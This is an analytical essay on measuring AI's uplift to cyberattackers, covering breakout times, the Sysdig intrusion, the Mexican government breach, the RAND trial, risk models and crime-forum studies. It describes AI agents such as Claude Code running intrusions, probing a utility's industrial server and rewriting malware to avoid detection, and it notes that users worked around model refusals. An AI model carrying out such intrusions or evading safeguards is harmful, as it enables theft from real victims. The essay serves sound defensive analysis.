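2. **Date what she finds.** A tool that predates capable AI models remains available in any comparison. A recent one may contain a model, or its author may have needed AI to write it. If the comparison removes all AI, that tool may have to go too.
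3. **Ask what skill the tools required.** Some work as soon as the user enters an address. Others need hours of adjustment for each victim, and a beginner may not understand the error messages.
4. **Look for the attacker's earlier use of anything similar.** The search should include the other members of his group and anything they did under other names, and should concentrate on the time before they had capable models.

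Suppose the freight company's novice asked his chatbot for a program to find and copy the customer records. Free tools for this have existed for decades, so the task was not new to the world. But he would have had to know which tool to use and how to run it on a company server, and he had never done anything like it. The age of the tools therefore does little to weaken the case that AI enabled his breach. The expert would get the same results from the first three steps, but at the fourth, her dozen earlier robberies would show that the task was not new to her.

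For GTG-10007, the first three steps would show that methods and tools for finding software flaws have long been public and that using them well takes considerable skill. The fourth step would matter most. Software makers often credit the people who report flaws to them, so an investigator who knows the members' names could check whether any of them were credited before they started using Claude. Earlier discoveries in similar products would suggest that AI mainly sped up their research. Finding none would be weaker evidence that AI enabled it, because people who intend to exploit a flaw have good reason not to report it.

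## Judging speed and scale

Security companies report speed and scale more often than any other sign of AI's influence. These signs matter especially when a skilled attacker used old methods, because AI may then have changed only how long the work took and how many victims the attacker could reach. But attackers automated their work long before they had language models, so a fast attack is evidence of uplift only if the analyst has a slower one to compare it with.

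### What to time, and against what

Investigators usually measure one of three intervals:

- **Disclosure to exploitation:** the time between the publication of a software flaw and the first attack that uses it.
- **Entry to spread:** the time between an attacker's first access to a network and his move to another machine inside it. Security companies call this breakout time.
- **Entry to theft:** the time between first access and the moment data starts to leave.

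Check Point's digest of threats for March and April 2026, which Express Computer reproduces, claims that the gap between disclosure and exploitation has shrunk from weeks to hours. This gap reflects the speed of the fastest attacker, not a typical one. If ten times as many people go after each new flaw, the first success will tend to come sooner even if nobody works any faster. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that attackers exploited 42% of vulnerabilities before public disclosure, so many flaws have no such gap.

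All three intervals can leave out the work an attacker does in advance. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes a criminal who used AI agents to refine ways around security software, work that Sophos thinks would have taken a human developer weeks. The time saved would not show up in the interval from entry to theft. Conversely, a thief who spent a month writing a script by hand could empty a database within seconds of getting in and appear to work at superhuman speed.

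The best comparison is with the same attacker's attacks on similar targets before he used AI, although practice and more tools would also have made him faster. Without such a record, the analyst can look at similar attackers who don't use AI. She should also estimate how long an ordinary script would take, since a script can match AI's speed on any job that someone has fully planned.

She also has to account for how easy the conditions were. The novice who attacked the freight company could have reached the customer records much sooner with the same chatbot if he had bought an administrator's password instead of an ordinary employee's, or if the network had no internal barriers.

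### CrowdStrike's breakout times

CrowdStrike put the average breakout time for criminal intrusions at 29 minutes in 2025. It calls this 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion the attackers began taking data within four minutes of getting in.

The company links the drop to AI, but its average covers criminal intrusions in general, whether or not they involved AI. Other changes could lower the average too. In an invented example, breakout takes 20 minutes when attackers log in with a valid password and 60 minutes when they start with malware. If the share of intrusions that start with a valid password rises from 30% to 77.5%, the average drops from 48 minutes to 29, although neither kind of attack has become faster. A shift that large in one year is unlikely, but a smaller one could explain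 part of the drop. CrowdStrike itself says that intruders now move through trusted identities and blend into normal activity.

Breakout time is also measured only for intruders who broke out. If defenders get better at catching slow intruders before they break out, the average falls even though the attackers haven't changed. The record of 27 seconds is no better as evidence of AI, because a prepared script can act that quickly.

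Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on adversaries, calls breakout time "the clearest signal of how intrusion has changed". That may be true for a defender, who has about half an hour to react whatever the cause. To estimate AI's contribution, CrowdStrike would have to compare intrusions with and without AI that began the same way and met similar defences.

### Timings from individual attacks

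On 10 May 2026, the security company Sysdig recorded an intruder who entered through a publicly known flaw in marimo, a tool for writing and running code in a web browser. The intruder found cloud credentials on the machine, used them to get a key to another server, and from there copied an internal database. Clark (2026) concludes in *AI agent at the wheel* that an AI agent directed the later stages.

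Clark says the whole attack took less than an hour, but his timestamps cover about 69 minutes. By his timeline, 48 of those minutes passed between the end of the first session and the first use of the stolen credentials, so the total mostly measures how long the intruder waited. The rest of the attack, from that first use to the last copying of data, took about six minutes, and the final stage took less than two.

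A person typing commands would probably have needed more than two minutes for the final stage, but a script might not have. Clark accepts that sophisticated scripts are also this fast and also use many connections at once. He bases his case for an agent on other evidence. The commands included a note in Chinese that means "See what else we can do", formatted their output for a program to read, and used information found only moments earlier. He also argues that the intruder guessed which tables the database contained, but this is less convincing because the intruder had requested a list of tables eight seconds before copying the first one.

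Even if Clark is right about the agent, we don't know how much time it saved. Sysdig describes this intrusion as the first by an AI agent that it has captured, and it had already seen attackers use the same flaw to steal cloud credentials. Those earlier attacks would make a good baseline, but Clark gives no timings for them.

Anthropic's cases involving GTG-50014, its name for suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, have the same gap. Besides the intruder who took over a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, Anthropic describes a breach of a software company that took only hours from first access to bulk theft. In another case, AI agents did nearly all the work when an affiliate collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which keep users signed in, from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

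That is about one set of tokens a minute, but the affiliate took them from a store of login sessions, apparently at a company that served all 40 organisations, rather than breaking into each one. He had also used his access to a software provider to extract data belonging to about 200 of its customers. One successful break-in at a shared supplier can produce hundreds of victims with or without AI. To estimate how much work AI saved, an analyst should therefore count the separate obstacles the attacker had to overcome, even if the number of victims is the better measure of harm.

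ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts followed by extortion, and Anthropic acknowledges that many criminals committed similar crimes before AI. If the affiliates took part in the group's earlier thefts, the natural comparison would be how long those took, but Anthropic doesn't provide any timings for them.

### How saved time can enable an attack

An analyst who has good evidence that AI saved time still has to ask what the attacker did with that time. Saved time can enable an attack if it lets the attacker beat a deadline, do more work than one person could otherwise manage, or profit from victims who weren't worth the trouble before.

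Suppose a company announces a flaw in its software and releases a patch 24 hours later. An attacker needs 40 hours to write a working exploit by herself and 5 with AI. With AI, she has 19 hours to attack before the patch comes out, whereas without it she would finish 16 hours after the release. AI therefore enables her attack on any victim who installs the patch immediately. If the patch took 48 hours, she would finish in time either way, and AI would only speed up the attack.

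Many organisations don't install patches immediately. Suppose 100 companies use the software, and 20 of them have installed the patch by hour 40. If the attacker breaks into all 100 at hour 5, AI enabled 20 of the breaches and accelerated the other 80, because she could still have attacked those 80 companies with her own exploit. The analyst needs to know when each victim fixed the flaw, as well as when the patch came out. She should also check whether anyone else published a working exploit. If one appeared at hour 20, the attacker could have used it before the patch arrived, so AI enabled none of the breaches.

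Labour is different because the limit is the attacker's own time. An operator who has 400 hours for a campaign and needs 150 hours per victim without AI could breach only two organisations. If she breaches nine with AI in the same time, AI only accelerated two of those breaches but enabled the other seven.

If we have no evidence about which two she would have chosen, the probability that AI was necessary for any particular breach is seven in nine, or 78%. If her plans show that she always meant to breach the tax office and the vehicle registry, AI probably accelerated those two breaches and enabled the other seven. AI's share of the harm can also differ from its share of the victims. If the tax office and the registry held 80% of the stolen records, the seven breaches that AI enabled account for only 20% of the theft.

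The result depends heavily on the assumption that every victim takes 150 hours. Attackers reuse their tools, so later victims might take less time. If the first took 150 hours and each later one took 60, the operator could have breached five organisations in 390 hours without AI, and AI would have enabled only four of the nine breaches. The 400-hour limit also works like a cut-off date, since with enough extra months she might have breached all nine without AI.

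Profit matters when the attacker has both the skill and the time. Suppose that robbing a small dental practice takes 100 hours, that the attacker values her time at $50 an hour, and that she expects to collect $2,000 on average. She would lose $3,000, so she leaves the practice alone. If AI cuts the work to 20 hours and costs her $100 in fees, she makes $900. AI enabled this robbery even though she could have carried it out at any time. (All these figures are invented.)

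Clark thinks the Sysdig intrusion points to this kind of change. He describes the shift as "one of cost, not capability", because an attacker with an agent pays for computing instead of spending engineering time on each new target. Some attackers don't even pay for the computing. According to Anthropic, someone in the GTG-50014 cases used an AI key stolen from a victim to attack other organisations for roughly three weeks.

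To show that AI made a particular victim worth attacking, an analyst would need evidence that the attacker had passed over similar victims before using AI. A shift towards smaller companies around the time he started using it would be some evidence of this. But cheaper stolen passwords, or a police operation that scared him away from large companies, could also cause that shift.

### The breach of the Mexican government

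The Mexican case that CSIS cites is the best test of these ideas, because the claims about AI's effect on scale are large and several companies have examined the evidence. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an attacker broke into nine Mexican federal, state and municipal bodies. Security Boulevard reports that the victims included the federal tax authority and the national electoral institute, and that the attacker exploited at least 20 security flaws.

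Gambit Security, a young security company, found the evidence while looking for traces of active hackers online. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that the material was publicly accessible and included long conversations with Claude. Gambit published its first account in late February and announced at the same time that it had raised $61 million from investors. It published a technical report on 10 April.

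The attacker used Claude Code for most of the technical work inside the victims' networks, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse what he had taken and suggest where to go next. He then gave those suggestions to Claude. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and private citizen records* gives the main figures from Gambit's technical report. More than 1,000 prompts led to over 5,000 commands, and Claude generated and executed about 75% of the remote activity. The attacker had more than 400 custom scripts, and the OpenAI model produced 2,597 reports on data from 305 internal servers.

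The theft included 195 million identities and tax records, 15.5 million vehicle records and 3.6 million records of property owners. Mexico has roughly 130 million people, so the 195 million presumably include companies, duplicates or people who have died. The Straits Times' *AI now carries out cyberattacks with little human input* (2026), which covers a later Check Point report, gives a total of 400 million records. The stolen data came to only about 150 gigabytes, despite the large number of records.

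One target was a water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Gambit asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to examine this part of the campaign. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how Claude, while exploring the utility's office network, found a server connected to the systems that run the utility's equipment. The attacker had shown no interest in such systems and no real knowledge of them. Claude identified the server as important and tried to guess its password, but failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the industrial systems. AI may well have enabled this failed attempt, since the attacker might never have noticed the server without it.

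Dragos also found that Claude had written a program of about 17,000 lines for use inside breached networks. The program relied on publicly known techniques, and Claude kept repairing and extending it during the campaign. Dragos estimates that AI reduced days or weeks of tool-building to hours. This is the best evidence in the case that AI saved time, because Dragos could examine the tools, although it still had to judge how long a person would have needed to build them.

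### Would the attack have needed a team?

In *AI Attacks Are No Longer Experimental*, Check Point attributes the whole campaign to a single operator and argues that the two models did thinking that would previously have required a skilled team. Check Point relies on Gambit's findings, so its agreement with Gambit isn't independent confirmation. Both companies also sell protection against such attacks.

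The attacker may not have acted alone. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government Records* (2026) agrees with Check Point that there was one attacker, but Live Science attributes the breach to a small group, and Gambit's first account also referred to a small number of individuals. Three people would have had three times as many hours available as one, which would make the claim that AI replaced a team much weaker.

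One person could have typed the 5,000 commands. The campaign lasted about 50 days, so that is roughly 100 commands a day, or an hour or two of typing. The harder work was deciding what to type and making sense of the results.

The 2,597 reports are better evidence that the work was more than one person could have done. If an analyst needed half an hour to study the data and write each report, all of them would have taken about 1,300 hours. Someone working 60 hours a week for seven weeks would have had 420 hours, so the reports alone would have kept more than three people busy. At ten minutes each, they would have taken about 430 hours, still slightly more than one person had. The times per report and the working week are invented. But a human thief wouldn't necessarily have written reports on 305 servers. If he knew he wanted the tax records, he could have ignored most of the other data.

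It is also hard to estimate hours of work from the number of scripts, because people who work with AI often produce many versions of the same program. Researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, saw this in a separate campaign in Brazil that they believe involved AI. The attackers tried to install nine versions of one tool within two hours, probably because the earlier ones kept failing. Counting these as nine programs would make the attackers look very fast, even though a competent developer who got the tool right the first time would have produced only one.

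The most important evidence against the team claim is that, according to Gambit, the attacker compromised several of the victim organisations with manual hacking methods (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). He could evidently get into some Mexican government networks without AI, so AI probably didn't enable every breach. It may still have enabled what happened afterwards at those organisations, if he couldn't have found his way around their networks or sorted what he took without it.

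Like the operator with 400 hours, the attacker could probably have breached some of the nine agencies without AI, but not all nine in seven weeks. Jay Deen of Dragos gave a better description than "AI did it" or "AI only saved time" when he told Cybersecurity Dive that Claude "accelerated" the broader intrusion, and that this enabled the attacker to expand across more networks.

The published accounts aren't detailed enough to support a more exact verdict. An analyst would need to know which agencies the attacker entered by hand, in what order, and how many hours he spent on each. The conversations that Gambit recovered may contain some of this information. They could also show whether he planned to attack all nine agencies before he started using AI, or moved on to new ones because the models suggested them.

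Without AI, the attacker might have used a team, but might also have robbed fewer agencies, taken a year over it, or bought access from other criminals.

### Efficiency and effectiveness

Maschmeyer (2026), a political scientist at Georgia Tech, argues in the Lawfare essay *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* that analysts who are impressed by speed confuse efficiency with effectiveness. An attacker is efficient if he does more with less effort, and effective if he reliably gets into the systems he wants, avoids detection and achieves his goals. Maschmeyer accepts that AI makes attackers more efficient, but sees little evidence that it makes them more effective.

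He attributes this to language models being good at detection, which defenders depend on, and bad at deception, which attackers depend on. He expects AI to help less and fail more often as attacks become more complex. The most capable groups, which go after the best-defended targets, should therefore gain the least. They might even do worse than they would by hand, because automation produces cruder work that defenders can spot.

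Maschmeyer applies this to the Mexican breach. About a month earlier, human hackers from a collective called Chronus had broken into Mexican government systems and taken more than 15 times as much data. He adds that the AI-assisted attacker had to guide the models through more than 1,000 prompts, which slowed him down. Maschmeyer wrote two days before Gambit released its technical report, but the report supports him on this point. Thomson Reuters quotes Gambit calling the breach "a hybrid, human-directed operation".

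The comparison with Chronus shows that hackers could steal a lot of data from the Mexican government without AI, but this attacker might still have needed it, because Chronus was a group and may have had more skill and time. Gigabytes are also a poor measure of what a theft achieved, because a few hundred scanned documents can take up as much space as a table with millions of tax records.

His treatment of GTG-1002 has a similar weakness. He takes the group's failure against most of its roughly 30 targets as a sign that AI adds little effectiveness, but human hackers often fail too. We can't tell whether AI made the group more or less effective without knowing how often it, or a similar group, succeeds when working by hand.

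Some of the later evidence counts against his view that models are bad at deception. In September 2026, Anthropic described a Russian espionage group whose AI agents tested its malware against security products and rewrote it until it went undetected. Avoiding detection is part of effectiveness as Maschmeyer defines it. But Anthropic doesn't report how often the agents succeeded, and says only that capable attackers could "at least in theory" outpace defenders in this way.

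The distinction itself is still useful, because efficiency matters much more for some goals than for others. A spy who wants one particular document from a well-guarded ministry gains little if AI lets him fail ten times as quickly. A criminal who will rob anyone doesn't need to be better at any single attack. Suppose he makes 10 attempts a year by hand and succeeds in 20% of them, but makes 100 with AI and succeeds in only 10%. His methods have become half as effective, and he robs ten victims a year instead of two. (These figures are invented.)

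Those eight extra victims suffer real harm, and if the attacker would never have targeted them without AI, AI enabled the attacks on them. Maschmeyer largely concedes this. He expects AI to give cybercrime and authoritarian repression "a major boost", mainly harming small organisations that can't afford good defences. His argument is therefore strongest for conflict between states, and it gives an analyst little reason to dismiss speed and scale when the attacker is a criminal with many weak targets to choose from.

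## Baselines from trials, risk models and incident counts

Timings from a real attack would be more useful if investigators knew how long the same work takes without AI. They can't get that figure from the attack itself, because it happens only once, either with AI or without it. The freight company's logs record what the novice did with his chatbot, but not when he would have given up without it.

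Without a record of the attacker's earlier break-ins, the analyst has to use a success rate from other people and decide which people are similar enough. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI raises the success rate from 2% to 10% among all novices who try to rob a company, and from 20% to 40% among those who start with a working password. If AI never hinders anyone, it was necessary for 80% of the successes in the first group and 50% in the second. The freight company's novice belongs to both groups, but the second figure suits him better because it accounts for his password, provided that someone has measured it reliably.

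Such figures can come from controlled trials, from risk models built on expert estimates, or from counts of incidents.

### The RAND trial

The trial for the UK's AI Security Institute is the best source for a baseline because it randomly assigned access to AI. RAND, an American research organisation, ran it between September 2025 and January 2026. Aguirre and colleagues gave the 157 participants challenges in network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The half with AI used models including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

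Randomisation lets us apply the limits on the probability of necessity without worrying that people who needed more help or had more skill chose to use AI. On the easiest of the three attack chains, the uplift was 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. The limits depend on the completion rates with and without AI as well as the difference between them, so the table combines RAND's differences with three invented rates of completion without AI.

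| Completed without AI (invented) | Novices who completed with AI | Share of those for whom AI was necessary | Technical participants who completed with AI | Share of those for whom AI was necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 64–100% | 15% | 33–100% |
| 30% | 48% | 38–100% | 35% | 14–100% |
| 60% | 78% | 23–51% | 65% | 8–62% |

If AI never caused anyone to fail who would have succeeded without it, the lower figure in each range is the exact answer. Technical participants probably completed the chain without AI more often than novices did, so the two groups belong in separate rows. If 10% of novices and 60% of technical participants could complete the chain without AI, AI was necessary for at least 64% of the novices' successes but perhaps only 8% of the technical participants'. The novices' share is eight times as large, although their uplift of 18 points is less than four times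 the technical participants' 5 points.

These ranges also treat the 18 and 5 points as exact, although the trial's uplift estimates were generally not statistically significant. As an invented example, suppose each half of the trial had 40 novices, and 30% completed the chain without AI and 48% with it. The usual 95% interval for the difference would run from about −3 to +39 points. With the rate without AI held at 30%, a true difference of 39 points would mean that AI was necessary for at least 57% of the successes with AI. If the true difference were zero, that minimum would be zero. A result like this is compatible with large uplift and with none, so it doesn't prove that AI didn't help.

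AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, by which they mean some mixture of basic skills and motivation to carry on. Without AI, a criminal who expects to be paid would still have a motive, and a friend or an online course could teach him the basics, so he might gain less from onboarding than a volunteer did. But someone like the freight company's novice, who would have given up on the first evening, might gain just as much.

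### Why the finishing times mislead

Among novices who completed a challenge, those with AI were 2.2 times as fast as those without. The ratio for technical participants was 1.4. Neither result was statistically significant, and adding participants wouldn't fix the bias that can come from comparing only people who finished. Participants were given AI at random, but if AI helps extra people finish, the finishers with AI are a different mix of people from the finishers without it.

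Two invented examples show how far this can distort the ratio. In both, 40 novices work without AI and another 40 work with it. Four of the novices without AI finish, taking six hours each, and 11 of those with AI finish. Of those 11, 4 are strong novices who could have finished without AI, and 7 are weaker ones who couldn't have.

In the first example, the strong novices ignore the AI and still take six hours, while the weaker ones have it do the whole job and finish in one hour. The average with AI is 2.8 hours, so finishers with AI look 2.1 times as fast as those without it, although AI didn't speed up anyone who could have finished without it. In the second example, AI cuts the strong novices' time from six hours to two, and the weaker ones take five. The average is 3.9 hours, so finishers with AI look only 1.5 times as fast, although AI made the strong novices three times as fast.

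AI enabled seven completions in each example, but it accelerated none of the others in the first and all four in the second. Yet the ratio of finishing times is higher in the first. A fairer method includes everyone in the trial and compares the share of each half that had finished after two hours, four hours and so on. This preserves the randomisation but doesn't show how much time AI saved any one person.

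### From volunteers to criminals

Almost nobody completed the two harder chains, with or without AI. The probability of necessity applies only to attacks that succeed with AI, so these chains include almost no relevant cases. They still provide a baseline, which is that people with limited skills, working without AI under the trial's conditions, almost always fail at tasks like these.

That baseline soon became more useful than the half of the trial with AI. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and they intervened mainly when a process got stuck. The trial's participants had eight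 hours and the chatbots of August 2025.

Suppose, using invented rates, that 2% of novices can complete a hard chain without AI and 95% can with an agent like this. AI would then be necessary for at least about 98% of the successes. This example changes only the AI and keeps the trial's challenge and people. An analyst who used the 2025 trial to argue that AI couldn't have enabled a novice's attack in late 2026 would be making a serious mistake.

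Still, RAND's researchers ran the agent themselves in the second study, so it wasn't a trial of novices. Sperisen and colleagues think anyone who can install Claude Code could do the same, but they acknowledge that some non-technical people may find even installing it daunting. The target systems also had no defenders to notice an attack and respond.

Models have improved again since then. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-protected simulated company network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The AI Security Institute, which had switched off the models' safeguards, did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The result therefore shows how quickly AI performance changes, but provides no new figure for people working without AI.

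Other differences between volunteers and criminals affect the baseline. A criminal can spend three months on a problem, ask other criminals for advice and buy a tool that does the hard part. These advantages raise the success rate without AI and make AI less necessary. He can also look for an easy victim, whereas the researchers chose the targets in the trial. But he may face defenders who are watching the network, and he risks prison, which could make an attack without AI less likely to succeed or to happen at all.

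Safeguards differ too. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those participants needed at least three further attempts. Aguirre and colleagues say the refusals made participants less efficient. An attacker who runs an open-weight model without such safeguards avoids these refusals but may be using a weaker model.

### How a risk model builds its baseline

No one can run a trial in which a spy agency attacks a ministry with and without AI. For such attacks, Murray and colleagues combine published figures with expert judgement. They model nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each, they calculate the expected damage per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success.

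Some risk models estimate the chance of success by dividing the attack into steps based on ATT&CK tactics. They multiply the chances of the steps together because the attacker has to succeed at every one. In an invented example, an attack has four steps with chances of 90%, 50%, 80% and 50%, so it succeeds 18% of the time. If AI raises the second step from 50% to 75%, the attack succeeds 27% of the time. AI was therefore necessary for at least a third of the successes with AI, since 9 of every 27 are extra. This breakdown can help an analyst who knows that the attacker used AI for only one step.

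The baseline figures come from government agencies, police, security companies, the press and past cases. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline model, and Murray and colleagues usually accepted the expert's corrections. They admit that the data are poor. Analysts most need to know the chance of success at each step, but good figures for it are scarce because attackers rarely reveal their failures and victims often hide attacks.

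The baseline is meant to describe attackers who get negligible benefit from AI, and Murray and colleagues argue that their statistics mostly come from before attackers widely adopted AI. But many of those statistics cover the two or three years before the study, when chatbots were already available. If some of those attackers benefited from AI, the baseline is too high, which makes the estimated uplift too low.

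### Expert estimates and simulated experts

To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues linked their risk factors to two sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag exercises, and BountyBench is built on real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The researchers asked experts to suppose that an AI could solve every task up to a certain difficulty and estimate, for example, how many criminals would attack small companies with ransomware.

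Nine of the 43 experts approached took part in a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them and then revise them. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and how confident they were that the true value lay between those two. The ransomware model alone required 50 such sets of estimates from each expert, so the human experts worked on only that model and not the other eight.

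For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented cybersecurity experts, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the ransomware model, where they could compare the two methods, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the model multiplies these estimates together, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'.

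The last stage is a Monte Carlo simulation, which carries the experts' uncertainty through to the result. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert considers plausible, and multiplies the values together. It repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain and divided the experts are, but not whether they are all wrong in the same direction.

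Murray and colleagues calculate volume uplift with this formula:

Volume uplift = (attempts per attacker with AI × number of attackers with AI) ÷ (attempts per attacker without AI × number of attackers without AI)

Suppose that 100 attackers would make 10 attempts each without AI, and that with AI there are 150 attackers who make 20 each. The number of attempts rises from 1,000 to 3,000, so the volume uplift is 3. Two-thirds of the attempts with AI are extra. But an analyst who knows something about the attacker can do better than two-thirds. The 50 newcomers would have made no attempts without AI, so all 1,000 of theirs are extra. The 100 established attackers would have made half of their 2,000 attempts anyway. (All these figures are invented, and they assume that nobody would have attacked more without AI.)

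The formula fails for kinds of attack that nobody would have launched without AI, because the denominator is then zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the industrial systems of a uranium plant. If AI made such attacks possible, it would have enabled every one of them, but no ratio could express the change. The method works best for crimes that are already common.

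Some of the model's results also come from how people and machines describe uncertainty. For espionage by top-level states and ransomware against large companies, the simulated experts' figures implied that the AI of the time reduced the total risk. They argued that AI tools could hinder such attackers, but Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts often gave much narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline.

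A narrower range can lower an average even when the best guess goes up. For quantities, the model uses a distribution whose average is the lowest value, plus four times the most likely value, plus the highest value, all divided by six. Suppose the baseline for the number of attackers is most likely 10, but could be anything from 5 to 100. The average is about 24. If a simulated expert says that with AI the number is most likely 12, with a range from 8 to 20, the average is about 13. The best guess has risen by a fifth, but the model would report that AI had almost halved the number of attackers. (The ranges are invented.)

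Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their model depends on judgement at almost every stage, including the choice of scenarios, the corrections to the baseline and all the estimates of AI's effect. They also assume that every attacker has full use of the AI's dangerous abilities, and they leave out new defences. An analyst can still learn from the model which steps experts expect to stop an attacker who has no AI. She can also replace any number she disagrees with and see how much the answer changes.

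### The surge of October 2026

Incident counts have the advantage of describing real attackers and victims. In the autumn of 2026, Reuters asked 16 security companies whether they were seeing more breaches. Most were, and many put the increase over the previous year at between 30% and 100%. ITPro's *Security firms face doubling in incidents thanks to AI* reports that some were so busy they turned clients away. The Israeli company Sygnia rejected as many victims on one day in late October as it had between January and June.

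The companies disagreed about the size of the surge:

| Company | What it reported |
|---|---|
| Sygnia | Attacks tripled in a year |
| Cisco | Incidents more than doubled |
| SentinelOne | Its busiest month ever for requests for help |
| Rapid7 | 41% more incidents, but no rise in severe ones |
| Sophos | No rise in incidents, but more billable hours |
| Huntress | No rise |

These companies did not all count the same thing. A request for help isn't yet a confirmed breach, and one difficult breach can take more hours than ten easy ones. The busiest companies may also have raised one another's figures by turning victims away. If Sygnia turns away a victim who then calls two competitors, three companies have received a request about one attack.

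Even if Rapid7's figure is right and AI caused the entire 41% rise, most of Rapid7's incidents would have happened anyway. There would be 141 incidents for every 100 a year earlier, so 41 of the 141, or 29%, would be extra. That share would be 23% if incidents had risen by 30%, and half if they had doubled. AI may have sped up some of the incidents that would have happened anyway, but a count can't show that. The comparison is also with 2025, when attackers were already using AI, so it measures the effect of a year's change in AI, not of AI as a whole.

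Several other causes are possible. In October, researchers disclosed several serious software flaws, including one called PHP2Shell. A flaw in widely used software can lead to a wave of break-ins with or without AI. But someone may have used AI to find the flaw or write the program that exploited it, so the two explanations aren't entirely separate. To distinguish them, an analyst could compare the wave with those that followed similar flaws before attackers had capable models. She would need to match the flaws by how many systems were exposed and how hard they were to exploit.

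Changes in a security company's clients can also look like changes in attackers. If a hypothetical company grows from 1,000 clients to 1,400 and 5% of them suffer an incident each year, its count rises 40%, from 50 to 70, although no client has become less safe. Companies that specialise in emergencies will see more of a sudden wave than companies that monitor small businesses all year, which might explain some of the gap between Sygnia and Huntress.

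Victims may also have reported more incidents. A month of alarming news, including a $6 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, could prompt companies to investigate oddities they would once have ignored. Better detection would also increase the number of reports. Either change would add mainly minor incidents, as would a wave of unskilled attackers with AI, so all three explanations fit Rapid7's pattern of more minor incidents and no increase in severe ones. Rapid7's vice-president, Christiaan Beek, also noted that the rise had happened over the whole year, so a few flaws disclosed in October can't account for all of it.

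When Sygnia tried to pay a ransom on a client's behalf, the criminals replied that they were too busy and would return when they had capacity. This is slight evidence against the idea that AI had removed attackers' limits on labour, since the criminals apparently had not automated negotiations, though they may have automated the break-ins.

### What criminals write on their forums

If AI were turning many beginners into capable hackers, we might expect them to discuss it. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, looked for such discussions in CrimeBB, a Cambridge University archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They selected 97,895 threads that contained AI-related words and began between November 2022 and 10 December 2025. Two researchers analysed about 3,200 of these threads closely, and one also read more than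 20,000 further discussions.

They found a lot of interest in AI but little sign that it had lowered the skill needed for hacking. Beginners mostly got more use from ready-made scripts than from AI-written programs. People who could already program saved time on routine code. AI made a larger difference in spam websites, social media bots and romance scams, where criminals already depended on automation.

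A beginner without AI can download or buy tools instead of writing his own. For common crimes, his baseline chance of success may therefore be well above zero, which makes it less likely that AI enabled any particular attack.

Hughes and colleagues later added threads up to 10 July 2026. By then, criminals had widely adopted Claude for programming, much as legitimate companies had, but beginners still complained that they couldn't produce anything useful with it. This is surprising, because Sperisen and colleagues had found that agents available in April could solve hard hacking challenges with little guidance. Perhaps few beginners had tried such agents, or safeguards stopped them. Forum members often complained that ways around a model's safeguards worked for only a few days or a week.

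The archive also leaves out private groups and state hackers, because it covers forums that anyone can join. Someone with a profitable new method has a good reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI had made a big difference, criminals would be selling tools and guides based on it, as they have done with earlier methods. This argument is reasonable for mass-market crime but weaker for a small group that makes more money by using its method than by selling it.

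The study's researchers had a language model sort the 97,895 threads, and it labelled only 106 of them (about 0.1%) as accounts of someone using AI to overcome a barrier. But when the researchers read the threads, they found that the model's detailed labels were almost always wrong, so the 0.1% is not an estimate of how many criminals AI had helped.

The forum evidence can be consistent with the cases in which low-skilled attackers broke into many companies with AI. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 beginners try to break into a company with AI and 100 succeed, but only 50 would have succeeded without it. If AI never hinders anyone, it changes the outcome for only one beginner in 200. Forum researchers will mostly find disappointment, because they mostly see posts from the 9,900 who failed. Investigators see the 100 successful attacks, and AI was necessary for half of them.

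### Comparing activity before and after a release

Events that suddenly change attackers' access to AI could help separate its effect from other causes. The simplest design compares activity before and after a model's release. Hughes and colleagues mention an earlier study that found more abusive internet addresses and more reports of cryptocurrency scams after the release of ChatGPT. To attribute the increase to ChatGPT, we have to assume that the earlier trend would have continued without it. That is hard to believe for cryptocurrency scams, because the exchange FTX collapsed in the same month ChatGPT was released.

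A comparison is more convincing if it shows which stage of a crime changed. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) divides discussions of fraud on Dread, a dark-web forum, into six stages. Discussions of the two late stages, in which fraudsters carry out the fraud and extract the money, did not mention AI in the 58 months before ChatGPT. The first mentions came 18 and 27 months after its release, and the two stages together contained only 8 AI events out of more than 1,000. If people who use AI for something also talk about it, this delay makes it unlikely that ChatGPT immediately transformed those stages. In the stages about capabilities and techniques, criminals were already discussing AI before ChatGPT was released.

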